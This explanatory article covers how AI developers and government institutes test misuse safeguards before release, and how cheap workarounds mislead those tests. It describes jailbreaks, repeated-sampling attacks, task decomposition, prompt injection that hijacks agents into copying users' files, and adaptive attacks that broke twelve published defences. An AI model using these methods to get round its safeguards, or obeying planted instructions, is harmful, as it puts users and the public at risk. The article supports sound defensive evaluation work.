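# How cheap workarounds undermine safety tests of AI systems before release

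## What a safety test before release is meant to show

Before a company releases a new AI model to the public, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer written requests. The tests deal with misuse, in which a user deliberately seeks the model's help to do harm, against the developer's wishes. Developers run many of the tests themselves, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run others.

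Companies and governments rely partly on safety tests when they decide about releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts. In 2025, several developers added protections to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

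A good result can still be misleading. Users can sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A *cheap workaround* is a change of approach that defeats a protection with far less effort than it took to build or test the protection. Testers who never try the workaround will wrongly conclude that the protection works.

### Two kinds of test and the argument that joins them

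A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, usually with its protections switched off. Testers often use a version that the developer has trained to answer every request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) calls this version the "pre-mitigation" assistant. Testers give it tasks that stand in for the steps of a real attack and compare its score with a threshold fixed beforehand. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the model's full ability, through careful prompting, extra tools or further training. Practitioners call this *elicitation*.

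A *safeguard evaluation* measures how hard it is to get prohibited help from a model in the form customers will use. *Safeguards* are the measures meant to prevent this help, such as training the model to refuse, filtering what users send and what the model returns, and monitoring use to find and close suspicious accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides them into system safeguards, which prevent people with access to the model from eliciting harmful behaviour; access safeguards, which prevent dangerous people from using the model; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other safeguards working over time.

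A decision to release needs both tests. At Google DeepMind, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe it, capability evaluations establish whether the company needs safeguards, and attacks by testers establish whether the safeguards are enough. Either result can feed a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An "inability" case rests on the claim that the model cannot do the harm. A "red teamed" case grants that it can, and rests on the strength of the safeguards. Once a capability evaluation shows that the model would be of real help to an attacker, Clymer and colleagues point out, the inability case is no longer available and the safeguards have to carry the argument. In steps, it runs:

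1. Without safeguards, the model could help a user cause serious harm.
2. With its safeguards on, people who want that help cannot get it, or cannot get it at a price they would pay.
3. Releasing the model with its safeguards on therefore keeps the risk below the developer's limit.

OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), followed the same steps. A Capabilities Report covered the first step and a Safeguards Report covered the second. An internal group used both reports to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" from the release.

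Step 2 is the hard one to establish because nobody can observe it directly. Testers observe only that they failed to get the help themselves. Shah and colleagues describe the argument that connects this failure to step 2, which is that if the company's own people could not misuse the model, an outsider could not either. They call this argument naive because an outsider may put in much more effort, and they propose compensating by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

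### Attacks, with a harmless example

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot that must never reveal the recipe for the bakery's best-selling cake. The bakery has trained the chatbot to refuse and added a filter that blocks any reply containing a list of ingredients. A capability evaluation would remove both safeguards and check whether the chatbot can recite the recipe correctly. If it gets the quantities wrong, the safeguards have little to protect.

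A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. A customer who asks what the baker needs to buy on Monday, and gets a cake's ingredients back in a chatty paragraph, has found a jailbreak. It is *narrow* if it works only for that cake and *universal* if it reveals most of the recipes the bakery keeps. Researchers differ on where narrow ends and universal begins. Clymer and colleagues use a strict definition of universal, under which the method must turn any question, automatically or with trivial effort, into one that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would.

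*Red-teaming* means having people or programs play the attacker to find failures before real attackers do. The bakery red-teams its chatbot when it offers the staff a prize for extracting the recipe.

A *static test* uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to how the safeguard being tested responds. The bakery runs a static test if it asks its new chatbot fifty questions that got the recipe out of last year's chatbot. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the attack based on how the particular safeguard works or responds. For example, an employee might see a reply blocked, guess that the filter looks for lists, and ask again for a paragraph.

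### Why a pass may not hold

If the new chatbot withstands all fifty old questions, the bakery knows only that those fifty fail. Step 2 requires something much stronger, that no question a determined customer could find and afford will succeed. In many fields, testing a sample can support a broader claim of this sort. An engineer who tests fifty bolts learns about the rest of the batch, because the bolts that go into the bridge come from that same batch. But an attacker chooses attacks after the safeguard is in place, watches how it responds, and keeps only the ones that work. Adding more of last year's questions makes the sample larger without making it more like what the attacker will try.

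Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish misuse from honest mistakes by an AI system. Where there is no adversary, they expect ordinary testing to drastically reduce the risk, as it does elsewhere in engineering.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should assume an attacker who knows the safeguard's design, a convention in computer security that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. They broke 12 published defences by tailoring attacks to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original tests of most had recorded almost no successful attacks. Even a sound test becomes outdated. The AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess safeguards regularly because new jailbreaks keep appearing after release.

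Researchers disagree about what a safeguard has to achieve. Nasr and colleagues disregard how much effort an attack takes. They give the attacker ample computing power and hold that a defence cannot count as robust if any adaptive attack of the general type they describe defeats it. Clymer and colleagues ask how long a user would have to spend getting past the safeguards and whether that much effort would deter misuse. Effort seems the better measure for a decision about release, because a developer who held to the strict standard might never release anything. According to the UK government's press release of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the Institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, though the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours between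 model generations. Step 2 therefore has to mention how much effort a bypass takes. Testers who use weak attacks will overestimate that effort, so adaptive testing is needed under either standard.

### Cost asymmetry and repeated attempts

*Cost asymmetry* is the gap between what an attacker spends to find one way through and what a defender spends to close them all. In its simplest form the attacker needs no ingenuity whatever. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same request can meet a refusal at one moment and an answer at the next. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

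1 − (1 − p)^k.

A safeguard that stops 98% of attempts will probably let through an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

If each attempt to get past a safeguard independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that to 5%, the developer must cut the chance of success per attempt to about 0.05%, close to a fortyfold improvement. An attacker who can automate the requests can then restore the original odds by making about 4,000 attempts instead of 100. A tester who makes only ten attempts against the original safeguard will miss the weakness about 82% of the time, because all ten will be refused.

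Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and show the effect on Llama 2-7B, a small and now old model. They sent it fifty plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak. The language model they used as a judge counted no successes when they took one answer per request, but counted successes on half of the requests when they took a hundred answers to each. Some of the answers were incoherent or off the point, and picking the best of a hundred also gives the judge a hundred chances to be wrong, so the 50% is probably better evidence that repeated attempts raise the success rate than of how much they raise it. The 50% is also the share of *requests* on which at least one attempt worked. Publications use the term *attack success rate* both for this and for the share of single attempts that work, and the two can differ greatly.

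Independent attempts with a single fixed p are an idealisation, and it can err in either direction.

The formula overstates the attacker's average success when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the requests succeed with probability 4% per attempt and the other half never succeed. The average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts at each request the attacker has succeeded on about 49% of them, while the formula gives 87%. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post, reports a real case from tests of hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails or files that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) will read. Against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model, the average success rate over five hijacking tasks rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25 tries. With p = 57%, the formula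 gives almost exactly 100%. Some of the five tasks succeeded far more often than others, and repeated tries add little on a task that almost never works.

For any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains. Averaged over many requests, it usually shrinks more slowly, as a power of that number, because the requests least likely to succeed come to dominate the average. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to forecast the results of longer attacks. It estimates the share of requests on which all N attempts will fail by multiplying the share on which the first n attempts all failed by (n/N)^α, where α depends on how success chances vary across the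 requests in the test. With α = 0.5, if every attempt has failed on 80% of requests after 100 attempts each, that share would fall to 8% after 10,000. Using 100 attempts per request, the paper's forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts were off by less than two percentage points on average, against about twelve for a simpler method. It also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on a single attempt but more successful by the fifteenth, so single-attempt scores may not rank attacks correctly.

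The formula instead underestimates the attacker's chance of success when the attacker learns. CAISI and the UK institute built new attacks specifically for that same Claude model, and success rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. The formula could not have predicted this from the 11% figure, because p itself had changed. A universal jailbreak has a similar effect, because the attacker only has to find it once and can then reuse it on every later request. Account bans and quick repairs help the defender by cutting short the run of attempts. A tester who wants to use the formula has to judge which of these effects is likely to be larger for the safeguard in question, and will often have to guess.

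### Where a test falls short

A system can pass a test without supporting step 2 if the testers tried the wrong attacks, as with the fifty old questions or a red team whose members all think alike. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources.

The testers may also have assumed too small an *attack budget*, meaning the money, time, skill, access and knowledge available to the attacker. In that case, they may have had the right idea but stopped too soon. Feng and colleagues observe that most safety benchmarks allow one attempt or a few, while real attackers can automate thousands. Clymer and colleagues construct a safety case whose conclusion depends on the explicit premise that red team members are more competent, on average, than the novices whose misuse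 the developer fears, and that they have competitive resources and good incentives.

The testers may also have tested the wrong thing. They commonly send one request at a time to the model as the developer built it, but an attacker isn't bound by either limit. In the bakery, a customer could ask about the flour on Monday, the sugar on Tuesday and the oven on Wednesday, and no single reply would look like a recipe. Testers who tried ten thousand times to get the whole recipe in one reply would never discover this. An attacker can also change the model itself if it is an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got around current safeguards by using new prompts, breaking tasks into steps, and making simple modifications to the model. Modification is the hardest of these for the developer to fix, because nobody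 can recall an open-weight model's parameters once they are public.

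## Setting the attacker's budget and the standard for success

An evaluation should start from a written claim that the result could prove false. "The model resists cyber misuse" is too vague to test. If testers get the model to write part of a malicious program, the developer can reply that the part was harmless, or that no real criminal would have gone to so much trouble. If they get nothing, nobody can tell which attackers would also fail. A testable claim must specify who is attacking, what they can spend, what they need to obtain to succeed, and when the testers stop.

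The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps, the first of which is to write down what the safeguards must prevent. The developer takes a rule from its usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyber attacks, and turns it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent that use. The Institute advises adding which attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions. Otherwise the requirement covers every attacker, including an intelligence service with years to work on an attack. The Institute's testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried, so none of those systems met the unqualified requirement.

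*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term *threat profile* for a description of the malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how harm would follow. One capability can need several profiles. For example, a criminal organisation and a nation state might both want to automate the search for software vulnerabilities, but they would use the results differently. A developer worried about both needs a separate claim and budget for each.

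### Why the limit falls on the attacker

Researchers who attacked image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, could define a test much more easily. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe the usual set-up. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%, and succeeded if the classifier then chose the wrong label. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack had to satisfy

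|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel i.

A computer could check both the limit and the label, and researchers could compare any two defences under the same limit.

Limiting changes to the picture made sense because the right label depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the model answers "dog", the attack has failed because the answer is correct. With language models, Rando and colleagues argue, a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the request looked like, so there is no natural limit on the request. Researchers usually let the attacker send any text, and in some studies they also let the attacker retrain the model. Success is also hard to define because "harmful" has no formal definition. For example, a user who pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful text back but learns nothing new.

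Rando and colleagues also report an opposing view, that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler because the developer only has to prevent one kind of behaviour on every input, while a classifier has to give the correct answer on every input. Even if that is right, testers still need to know when to stop looking. If the attacker can send any text, testers have to limit the attacker's resources instead, just as image tests limited the change to each pixel to 8/255.

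### The parts of an attack budget

A safeguard that withstands one attacker in testing should usually withstand another who has less of every resource. The test result is much less informative about an attacker who has less time but knows more about the filter. Testers therefore need to state each part of the budget separately.

*Money* pays for requests to the model, computing power to generate attacks automatically, and people. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) looked at developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time against models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Testers who could afford only one try would have reported a lower success rate for the same models.

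A budget should state time in both working hours and calendar days. A team that works for two weeks before release can use only the methods known in those two weeks, while attackers can continue for as long as the model is on sale and read whatever others publish in the meantime.

*Skill* includes both getting past safeguards and making use of the answers, and a person may have one without the other. Passing a test against novices is weak evidence of safety if novices can copy an expert's method. NIST therefore recommends that developers consider what may become public about circumventing the safeguards, and how quickly they could repair a flaw. Automation also lets attackers buy capabilities that once required skill. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that manual attacks still outperformed automated ones at finding the worst failures. A year later, the AI Security Institute introduced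 an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The number of *accounts* an attacker has matters when the developer closes suspicious ones. If each attempt again has a 2% chance of success and the developer closes an account after 20 attempts, an attacker with one account has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker with ten accounts has a 98% chance. A developer who exempts the testers' accounts from closure will learn how well the model and its filters resist attacks, but not whether closing accounts helps.

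*Access* ranges from using a chat window, to sending requests from a program through an interface (an API), to having the model's parameters. NIST recommends finding the lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds. If a model passes a test run through the chat window, that is poor evidence that it would withstand a customer who can retrain it through the API. For an open-weight model, the same result is very little evidence of safety, because an attacker doesn't need to use the chat window.

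Knowledge of the defence is the part of the attacker's budget that testers can most easily leave out by accident. NIST recommends giving the red team at least as much information as an attacker would have, and stating any gaps in the team's knowledge of the safeguards. If the testers did not know how a filter worked, their failure to get past it is evidence only about attackers who do not know either, and the developer is relying on attackers not finding out.

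Testers will rarely match every part of a serious attacker's budget. NIST suggests making up the difference elsewhere, for example by giving the red team extra access or dividing a complex task into pieces. Nobody knows how much extra access makes up for a given shortfall in hours, so testers have to use their judgement. A safeguard that withstands a team with extra help has passed a harder test, but if the team breaks through, the developer still has to ask whether an outsider could have done it without the help.

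### Official guidance on the design of tests

The EU has gone furthest towards making such tests an obligation. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary and was written by independent experts, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, among others, have signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

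The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers they are concerned about. They must also test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and hostile retraining, and do so more thoroughly when their judgement that a risk is acceptable depends more on those safeguards. Evaluation teams must have enough time and adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. For most risks and methods, the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate. That period includes designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests, so the time left for attacking may be much shorter.

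Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

NIST's voluntary guidance, a second public draft from January 2025, is more specific about the red team. NIST recommends that the developer give the team a clearly defined task, choose a measure of success, and offer members incentives to succeed. The developer should also compare the team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's, and consider waiving terms of service that would hinder the team. The record of each exercise should include the team's composition, goal, resources, access and time, which is most of what an outsider needs to reconstruct the budget.

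In its principles, the AI Security Institute treats red-teaming as one source of evidence among several. Developers can attack the safeguards together or one at a time, run static tests on existing sets of requests, and use AI techniques to test robustness automatically. The Institute recommends that third parties either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

Neither NIST's practice on red-teaming nor the EU's appendix on evaluations gives a figure for the resources a jailbreak test should assume an attacker has. The EU code does give figures for attacks on an organisation. Its glossary defines outside attackers who do not work for a state as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million, and major attack infrastructure already in place. This shows that officials can specify an attacker's budget, though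 this one would be demanding for jailbreak tests. Ten people working 160 hours a month for four months put in 6,400 hours, while two testers working eight-hour days for 20 business days put in 320.

### What counts as success

The developer also has to decide what the attacker must obtain to succeed. A strict safety claim fails if the model gives one harmful answer, while a more lenient claim fails only if someone finds a universal jailbreak. Two evaluators testing different claims can therefore examine the same narrow jailbreak and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

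The right standard depends on how the harm would happen. If one answer is enough to cause it, a narrow jailbreak is a complete failure of the safeguard. But many attacks take several steps. Suppose an attacker needs the model's help with all ten steps, and a jailbreak works on each step independently with probability q. The chance of getting help with all ten is q^10, which is about 0.1% if q is 50%, 35% if q is 90%, and 90% if q is 99%. A jailbreak that works on half of requests and one that works on nearly all of them may both be called "universal", but the second is far more useful to this attacker. The calculation can also understate the danger of a narrow jailbreak, because an attacker who already knows nine of the steps needs help with only the tenth.

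An answer may also comply with a request and still be useless. Compliance is easy to measure because a second language model can judge the answers, but Rando and colleagues describe several faults in this method. Many such judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless, which makes the safeguard look worse than it is. Other faults make the safeguard look better than it is. An attack that works on the model may also work on the judge, which then marks a harmful answer as harmless. And if a developer uses the same judge inside its output filter, the filter will block everything the judge would have marked as harmful, so the safeguard will get a perfect score whether or not it works.

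Measuring usefulness takes specialists, or tasks with outcomes that testers can check. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise have trouble telling whether instructions for building a bomb would work. Testers cannot carry out the real crime, so they use substitute tasks, which NIST recommends be at least as easy as the real outcome. If the substitute is harder, a red team could fail at it while a criminal succeeded at the real crime. One practical approach is to reuse the tasks from the capability evaluation. If the jailbroken model scores about as well as the version without safeguards, the attacker has obtained real help.

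### A worked example

Here is one way to turn "the model resists cyber misuse" into a testable claim. The figures are invented.

- **Attacker:** a criminal group of up to four people who can program but have never developed attack software professionally.
- **Budget:** 200 working hours within six weeks; $20,000 for model use and computing; 20 accounts, which the developer may close as it normally would; ordinary paid access; and everything published about the safeguards.
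- **Tasks:** 40 tasks that stand in for steps of an intrusion, all of which the model can complete with its safeguards off.
- **Threshold:** a single method with which the model completes at least 20 of the 40 tasks, according to security specialists who do not know how the testers obtained the answers.
- **Stopping rule:** testing ends when a second tester has reproduced a success from a new account, or when the 200 hours run out. If the developer changes the safeguards, the count starts again.

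The claim is that such a group, with this budget, will not find such a method. One reproduced success refutes it. The stopping rule prevents the developer from ending the test after 120 hours without a successful attack and reporting a pass at 200. It also prevents the developer from fixing weaknesses as they appear and counting the hours spent on the old version towards the new one.

The threshold also matters. Suppose a tester finds a method in the sixth hour that works on one of 40 tasks. The claim would still hold, but if the standard were a single harmful answer, the safeguard would have failed on the first day. The testers should record the method in either case, since that task may be the one step a particular attacker lacks.

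To see how the budget affects the result, suppose that the chance of finding a working method is the same in every hour, and that teams like this one need 300 hours on average. A system then passes a test of h hours with probability e^(−h/300). The table assumes that money and accounts grow or shrink with the hours.

| Budget | Chance that the safeguard passes, if the average search takes 300 hours | Average search times that a pass makes implausible |
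|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 72% | under 33 hours |
| 200 hours | 51% | under 67 hours |
| 2,000 hours | 0.1% | under about 670 hours |

The safeguard is the same in every row. With a budget of 200 hours, it is about as likely to pass as to fail. With half that budget it will probably pass, and with ten times that budget it will almost certainly fail.

The last column shows what a pass implies about the average search time. If the average search took m hours, a team would find nothing in h hours with probability e^(−h/m), which is below 5% when m is less than about h/3. A pass at 200 hours is therefore good evidence only against averages below 67 hours. If the true average were 100 hours, the safeguard would pass a 200-hour test 14% of the time, even though a group with 200 hours would have an 86% chance of breaking through.

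So testers who only match the attacker's hours have not shown that the attacker will probably fail. To show, with the same 5% standard, that a group with 200 hours has at most a 10% chance of success, testers would need about 5,700 hours without a success, or 28 times the group's budget. This figure is only a rough guide because it assumes a constant rate of success, whereas real testers may speed up as they learn or slow down as they run out of ideas. Few developers could put in that many hours anyway. That is a good reason to give testers the advantages NIST suggests and to leave a *margin of safety*, NIST's term for a buffer that allows for what attackers may learn after release. NIST advises a larger margin where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain.

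### Whether the budget is only a guess

A sceptic could object that the 200 hours are guesswork. Developers have no reliable figures for how many people would attack a model or how much they could spend. NIST acknowledges that information about some threats, such as biological weapons, may be closely guarded, and that developers may lack the expertise to assess them. An exact figure can hide this uncertainty, and a developer that sets its own figure can choose one low enough for its model to pass.

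These problems are real, but leaving out the budget solves none of them. Every test is done by a limited number of people in a limited time, and if a company reports only that its red team found nothing, readers have to guess those limits. If the company states that the team had 200 hours, an outsider who thinks criminals would spend 2,000 can discount the result.

The research on image classifiers is a partial precedent. Real attackers had no reason to keep to the 8/255 limit, and Rando and colleagues describe resistance within such limits as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Researchers could still use the limit to compare defences. A rough estimate of the attacker's budget is similarly useful when a safeguard fails. If two testers break through in an afternoon, it hardly matters whether criminals have three months or six. The estimate matters much more when the safeguard passes,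 because the developer may release the model based on that result, and the estimate can be wrong even if the testers state it openly.

Developers can limit the damage from a bad guess by fixing the budget before testing starts and publishing when each attack succeeded along with the verdict. If the safeguard failed at hour 130, readers can work out that it would have passed a 100-hour test and failed a 200-hour one. Budgets also need updating. Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. Their main example is the poisoning of training data with as few as 250 documents, which is a different kind of attack from a jailbreak, so the evidence for jailbreak budgets is thin. But if the trend holds for jailbreaks too, attackers will be able to do more in 200 hours each year, and testers who keep the same hours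 and tools will be simulating a weaker attacker than the one they specified.

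## Using earlier test results without being misled by them

Few developers can pay for thousands of hours of new testing, so evaluators also rely on existing results, such as tests of the previous model, scores on public sets of attacks, and papers about the safeguard. These results cost little and can be informative, but evaluators often trust favorable ones more than they should.

Once a jailbreak is public, a developer can train the next model to refuse it. The jailbreak then fails even if the model is no harder to attack in other ways. Researchers also know the public test sets when they design defences. Nasr and colleagues found that researchers designed many defences using examples of known attacks, and that defences reporting near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Attackers also abandon methods that defences stop,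 so a test made up of last year's attacks increasingly measures resistance to methods that few serious attackers would still try.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard blocks all 500 attacks in a public collection. If an attack drawn from that collection succeeds with probability p, all 500 fail with probability (1 − p)^500. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.6%. A shortcut for this calculation is the *rule of three*. After n independent attempts without a success, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

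The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 500. If attackers use a new kind of attack in a share w of their attempts, their overall success rate is

(1 − w) × p_old + w × p_new,

and the test limits only p_old. With p_old at 0.6%, p_new at 80% and w at just 10%, the overall rate is about 8.5%. The 500 blocked attacks tell the testers nothing about p_new, and an attacker who has watched the old attacks fail will push w towards 100%.

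The limit can be too low even for old attacks. A collection of 500 attacks may contain 50 wordings of each of 10 ideas. If the wording makes little difference, the testers have in effect tried only 10 attacks, and 10 failed attacks only show that the success rate is below about 26%. The limit also applies to a single attempt, and an attacker can make many.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

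*The Attacker Moves Second* gives the most thorough comparison of old attacks with new ones. Nasr and 13 co-authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere, released it in October 2025, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, accepted it for 2026. The team tested 12 defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection, which here means hijacking an AI system through planted instructions.

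The defences fall into four classes:

- **Added instructions.** Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time against both. RPO adds wording that a program has optimised against earlier jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks beat it 98% of the time.
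- **Training on attacks.** The designers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against the first two. For MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from the 2% its designers had reported to 96%.
- **Filters.** Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate programs that check text for signs of an attack. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model behind the filter, adaptive attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against PIGuard.
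- **Secrets.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the adaptive attack got past it in every trial. An automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that had the published design succeeded 95% of the time.

For each defence, the team chose the attack method it thought most likely to work. In every method, a person or program repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the responses and revises the promising attempts. The most widely used method was an automated search with up to 800 tries per scenario. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and defence.

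The table compares this search with a static attack, which uses a single template from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for AI agents that do office and travel tasks. It shows the percentage of scenarios in which each attack worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
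| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini gets a perfect static score in every row, even with no defence. An evaluator with only those scores couldn't tell the eight set-ups apart and would think all of them safe. The study used 80 scenarios, and by the rule of three, 80 failed attacks put an upper limit of just under 4% on the attack success rate. That limit may well be correct for this one template. The adaptive rates are 12 to 20 times higher because the search wasn't restricted to that template.

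The static scores do contain some information. PIGuard had the lowest static scores overall, and on three of the four models it was also the hardest defence to break. But MELON also had a static score of 0% on Gemini, and attacks then broke it in 89% of scenarios. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

### What human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. The participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could watch what the agent did and try again, and they beat every challenge.

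The automated search and the competition had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. The search compared much better with individual participants. Of the three who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

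Most individual submissions failed, and only about 1% to 2% worked against GPT-5 with MELON in place. A developer could truthfully report that figure as the attack success rate, but an attacker would only need a copy of one submission that had worked. When an earlier report gives an average over many testers, the evaluator should look for the best tester's result.

### How far the study's results extend

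Nasr and colleagues set aside the attacker's costs, so their results do not show how much a criminal would have to spend to break a defence. They tested most defences one at a time, without the account bans and human review that a large developer might add. Some of their automated attacks also received more feedback than an ordinary customer would, including a filter's confidence that a text was malicious. The attacks' success rates are therefore poor estimates of how often outsiders would succeed against a commercial system with several layers of protection.

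The study also left out "plan-then-execute" designs, a promising class of defence in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so instructions hidden in that material cannot change the plan. The team skipped these designs because its attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. It also noted that the designs suit only a limited range of tasks. The failure of the 12 defences it did test doesn't prove that every possible defence would fail the same way.

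Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested as protection against misuse by the user, which is the focus of most safety tests before release. Both failed almost completely, but two cases are weak evidence for a general claim about jailbreaks. The broader finding that a static score can be near zero when the adaptive score is near 100% has much more support because it held across all four classes.

### The earlier history with images

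Research on image classifiers had the same problem earlier. Nasr and colleagues recount that between 2017 and 2020, leading conferences published defences against subtly altered pictures, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In a 2017 paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such pictures. Their attacks fooled the classifier and the detector at the same time, just as later attacks on language models fooled both the model and its filter.

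Training a classifier on fresh attacks, optimised against it as it learned, gave real protection, though only against the kind of alteration used in training. Training it on a fixed set of altered pictures failed against adaptive attacks.

Testers of image classifiers could also use a cheap, standard program that found the weaknesses in most image defences better than any person could. According to Nasr and colleagues, the equivalent programs for language models are slow, expensive to run and less reliable than expert humans. A developer who only runs one standard program on a language model has therefore not done an adaptive test.

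### How much attackers gain from watching the defence

In CAISI's hijacking tests, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. An evaluator who saw only the results for the old attacks would have been misled into concluding that the agent was becoming secure.

The 81% is unlikely to be a fluke of the chosen tasks. The red team developed its attacks on a random subset of tasks in a simulated workplace and measured success on tasks it had held back. The same attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings. An old test can omit the worst outcomes as well as the most effective attacks. CAISI also added more serious goals that the public benchmark had lacked, such as running a program from an untrusted website and copying out a user's files, and frequently got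 the agent to pursue them.

The CAISI comparison changed the attack and the amount of human effort at the same time. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) changed fewer things at once. It had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios, such as persuading an assistant to approve a vulnerable program or reveal another user's password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies, but the defender started each round afresh, as if in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests.

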